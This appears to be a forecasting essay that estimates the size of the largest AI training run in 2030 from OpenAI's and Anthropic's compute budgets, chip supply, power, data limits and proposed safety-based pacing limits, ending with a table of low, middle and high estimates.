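Through 2028, OpenAI could stay on the trend in training compute with a small fraction of its research budget. In 2029, it would need about the same share that final training runs took in 2024. In 2030, staying on the trend would require another 4.6-fold increase in training compute, but the budget falls and cheaper chips only just make up for the fall. A single run on the trend would then take half of all R&D compute, and a run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP would take all of it.

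No developer with known figures has put close to half of its R&D compute into final runs, let alone into a single one. So if OpenAI sticks to its February budget, its largest run will most likely fall behind the trend in 2030, by a factor of about five if the share is still 10%.

The 2030 budget is the least reliable number in the table. OpenAI has raised its compute forecasts since February, and the planned fall in R&D compute looks like a way to reach a cash-flow target. If R&D compute were $150 billion in 2030, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP would use a third of it. That would still be a very large bet, but a company might make it if each larger model had clearly paid for itself.

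### Small runs at a company with a large budget

Anthropic's recent experience suggests that developers may not want such large runs. According to You, the company spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and by the third quarter of 2026 it was spending at about ninety times that rate, almost $40 billion a year. Yet Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*).

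Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, made the same statement on social media that day. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that he said some of these models had advanced the frontier and that outsiders had generally overestimated their training compute. He later clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning, according to backslashN.

At $2 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million. If Anthropic's gross margin is 70%, its R&D compute spending in 2026 is about $14 billion, enough for a hundred such runs. Ten percent of that spending would pay for a single run of 10²⁷ FLOP. Most of Anthropic's released models were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP.

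The comparison makes the formula look somewhat less accurate than it is, because Anthropic developed the models of early 2026 largely in 2025, when its R&D compute was only $4.1 billion. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have taken about 3% of that budget, still well below 10%.

Kaplan's statement allows for a few larger models among those released, and Nesov thinks Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, probably exceeded 10²⁶. The statement also does not cover unreleased models. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) points to three internal models in Kaplan's charts, from August, September and November 2026. The November model scored far above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model available to customers.

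Anthropic's next big run may be much larger. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei wrote that the company had delayed pretraining its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment first. Nesov guesses that this run will take around 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP. Before Kaplan's disclosure, he had expected 6×10²⁷, counted in 8-bit operations. A run of 1.5×10²⁷ FLOP would cost about $2.1 billion, or 11% of a year's R&D compute at Anthropic's estimated third-quarter rate. If he is right, the 10% rule works for Anthropic's largest run, even though it fails badly for most of its models.

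The disclosure is therefore good evidence that a developer can build competitive models for about 1% of its research budget. It is weaker evidence about the size of the largest run, and weaker still about other companies. McCandlish said Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he does not know their figures.

Forecasters should at least lower their projections of how many large models there will be. Epoch AI projected in May 2025 that around 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 will not be among them.

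### Where the rest of the money goes

Some of the compute in a training run goes to reinforcement learning, which costs more per FLOP because it uses chips less efficiently. If a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP, half of it for reinforcement learning at 10% utilisation, the reinforcement learning costs $280 million and the rest costs $70 million. The total is $350 million, compared with $140 million if reinforcement learning ran at the same utilisation as the rest. The higher total would still be only 2.5% of Anthropic's estimated spending on R&D compute for 2026.

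Developers also spread their compute for final training runs over more models. They sell several sizes at once and replace them often, because customers quickly move to newer ones. Ten models of 10²⁶ FLOP each would take about a tenth of Anthropic's R&D compute at the standard price, the same share that OpenAI's final runs took in 2024. Total spending on final runs can therefore grow as fast as the budget even if the largest run grows more slowly.

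Experiments take much of the remainder. A test at a thousandth of the scale of a 10²⁶ run costs about $140,000, so half of Anthropic's R&D compute budget would pay for 50,000 of them. Many of these tests look for ways to train a better model with the same amount of compute, and McCandlish attributes much of the recent improvement in capabilities to such algorithmic progress.

Better training data also reduces the compute needed for training. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different pairings of public datasets and model designs from each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data reduced the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12, and better model designs reduced it by a factor of 3.7. If the two gains multiply, the total is a factor of 44 over six years, or almost 1.9 a year. Efficiency at the frontier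 may have improved at a different rate, because the largest models in the study used a ten-millionth of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP run and developers also have private data and methods.

Efficiency alone does not explain small training runs, however. In the simplest formula for dividing compute, a method that doubles the value of each training operation adds the same amount to quality whatever the size of the run, so the best share of compute for training does not change. A developer should then use as much compute on the run as before and get a better model. Epoch AI similarly argues that major improvements in algorithms, such as the Transformer design behind today's language models, did not interrupt the growth in training compute, and that many were valuable because they made larger runs worthwhile.

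The cost of serving is a better explanation. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run with a hundred times as much compute produces a model ten times as large, which costs about ten times as much per token to run. Customers may not pay that much more for a better answer. A developer with a large business therefore has good reason to keep most of its models small and improve them through experiments, data and reinforcement learning. It can still occasionally train a very large model for difficult work or to generate training data for smaller ones.

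Budgets can also grow faster than the supply of useful text. Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that natural text will run out towards the end of the decade. In his example, a model that is trained with 4×10²⁷ FLOP and activates only a small part of its parameters for each token would ideally train on 400 trillion tokens. By the same rule, a 10²⁹ FLOP run would ideally use about 2,000 trillion. Two open models from 2025 used 36 trillion and 40 trillion. Developers can repeat a dataset about five times with little loss, which would stretch 40 trillion tokens to 200 trillion. Epoch AI is more optimistic, because images, video and audio could increase the supply tenfold or more and models can generate their own training problems. But these sources may be less useful than text, which would make a very large run a worse investment.

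### Chips

The world is probably making enough chips for a 10²⁹ FLOP training run. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the computing capacity added each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Growth may have been slowing further, but the signs were not statistically significant and could reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips. Google's supplier Broadcom alone shipped the equivalent of 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is more than all the computing capacity OpenAI had nine months earlier.

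At 40% utilisation, a three-month run of 10²⁹ FLOP needs 32 million H100 equivalents, twice the number operating worldwide at the end of 2025. If the global stock of chips also grew 2.5-fold a year, it would pass 600 million by the end of 2029, and the run would need about 5% of it. If growth slowed to 1.6-fold a year, the stock would reach only 105 million, and the run would need almost a third of it. No single developer is likely to control that large a share and use all of it for one run.

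Growth in computing supply of 2.5-fold a year would be extremely expensive. If a dollar buys 30% more computing each year, an H100-hour would cost 70 cents by 2030. At that price, using 600 million H100 equivalents for a year would cost about $3.7 trillion, nearly twenty times OpenAI's forecast compute budget. Either computing will get cheaper much faster than it has, or supply will grow more slowly.

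The companies that buy most of the chips are already near the limit of what their businesses can finance. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected in June 2026 that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash from their operations in the third quarter. They can borrow, but not indefinitely. Vladimir_Nesov expects that funding won't sustain the growth of training runs past about 2029 unless AI is a transformative commercial success by then.

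### Power and construction

Power is harder to assemble than chips, because ten gigawatts exceeds the output of all but the largest power plants. Ten gigawatts would be a third of the 30 that OpenAI aims to have by 2030, and about two-thirds of the roughly 15 that its February budget would pay for. A developer can spread a run over several sites, as Google did for an early Gemini model, or use off-grid gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. Epoch AI thinks the largest runs should reach at least several gigawatts. Three gigawatts of GB200s would give about 1.1×10²⁸ FLOP in three months, and chips twice as efficient would give about 2.2×10²⁸.

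The largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 100,000 H100s in September 2024, 200,000 in February 2025 and 300,000 in June 2025. Epoch AI finds that the largest site's capacity has doubled every seven months. At that pace, one site would have the equivalent of the 32 million H100s needed for a 10²⁹ run by mid-2029. But that is 3.3-fold growth a year, faster than the supply of new chips is growing. The largest site would need an ever larger share of the world's chips, so the pace cannot last indefinitely.

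Because data centres take time to build, developers reserve them one or two years ahead. A company that wants to begin a training run of this size in early 2030 must therefore commit to most of the capacity in 2028 or soon after, before it knows how well its 2029 models will sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed contracts large enough to make such a run possible, and they could use the same capacity to serve customers if the run no longer seemed worthwhile.

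Governments or the developers themselves may also limit training runs for safety reasons. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. Companies would not cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed the idea of shared measures but saw drawbacks in relying on loss. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls for legislation to pace frontier AI. A binding limit could affect the size of training runs in 2030 more than any budget, though a delay of six weeks would hardly change the estimate.

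### The largest run in 2030

A reasonable range for the size of a training run under these budgets is 4×10²⁷ to 10²⁹ FLOP, with about 2×10²⁸ in the middle. All three estimates below assume 40% utilisation, a three-month run, a price of $2 per H100-hour in 2026, and 30% more computing per dollar each year after that.

| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| R&D compute in 2030 | $97 billion | $97 billion | $150 billion |
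| Share in the largest run | 2% | 10% | 33% |
| Cost of the run | $1.9 billion | $9.7 billion | $50 billion |
| Size of the run in FLOP | 4×10²⁷ | 2×10²⁸ | 10²⁹ |
| H100 equivalents needed | 1.3 million | 6.3 million | 32 million |
| Power, if 10²⁹ FLOP takes 10 gigawatts | 0.4 gigawatts | 2 gigawatts | 10 gigawatts |

At the low end, a developer would follow OpenAI's February budget but act more like Anthropic has with most of its models, spending its money on experiments, data and many models of moderate size. It might do this because very large models cost too much to serve or because of an agreed limit. The low-end run would still be about eleven times as large as one that used 10% of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024.

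Reaching the high end would require OpenAI to abandon the planned fall in R&D compute, spend a third of its research budget on one model, and secure 10 gigawatts of much more efficient chips. Larger models would also have to keep improving enough to justify the cost. This is possible, but little in the developers' recent behaviour suggests that they are preparing to concentrate so much of their research on one run.

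Google could exceed the range even if OpenAI's plans don't change. It owns its chips, does not publish a budget for frontier AI, and can pay for a large run from its other businesses. The range also depends on how developers count operations. A run in 8-bit arithmetic could reach 2×10²⁹ operations for the same $50 billion, even on chips where 8-bit arithmetic is only the usual twice as fast as 16-bit.
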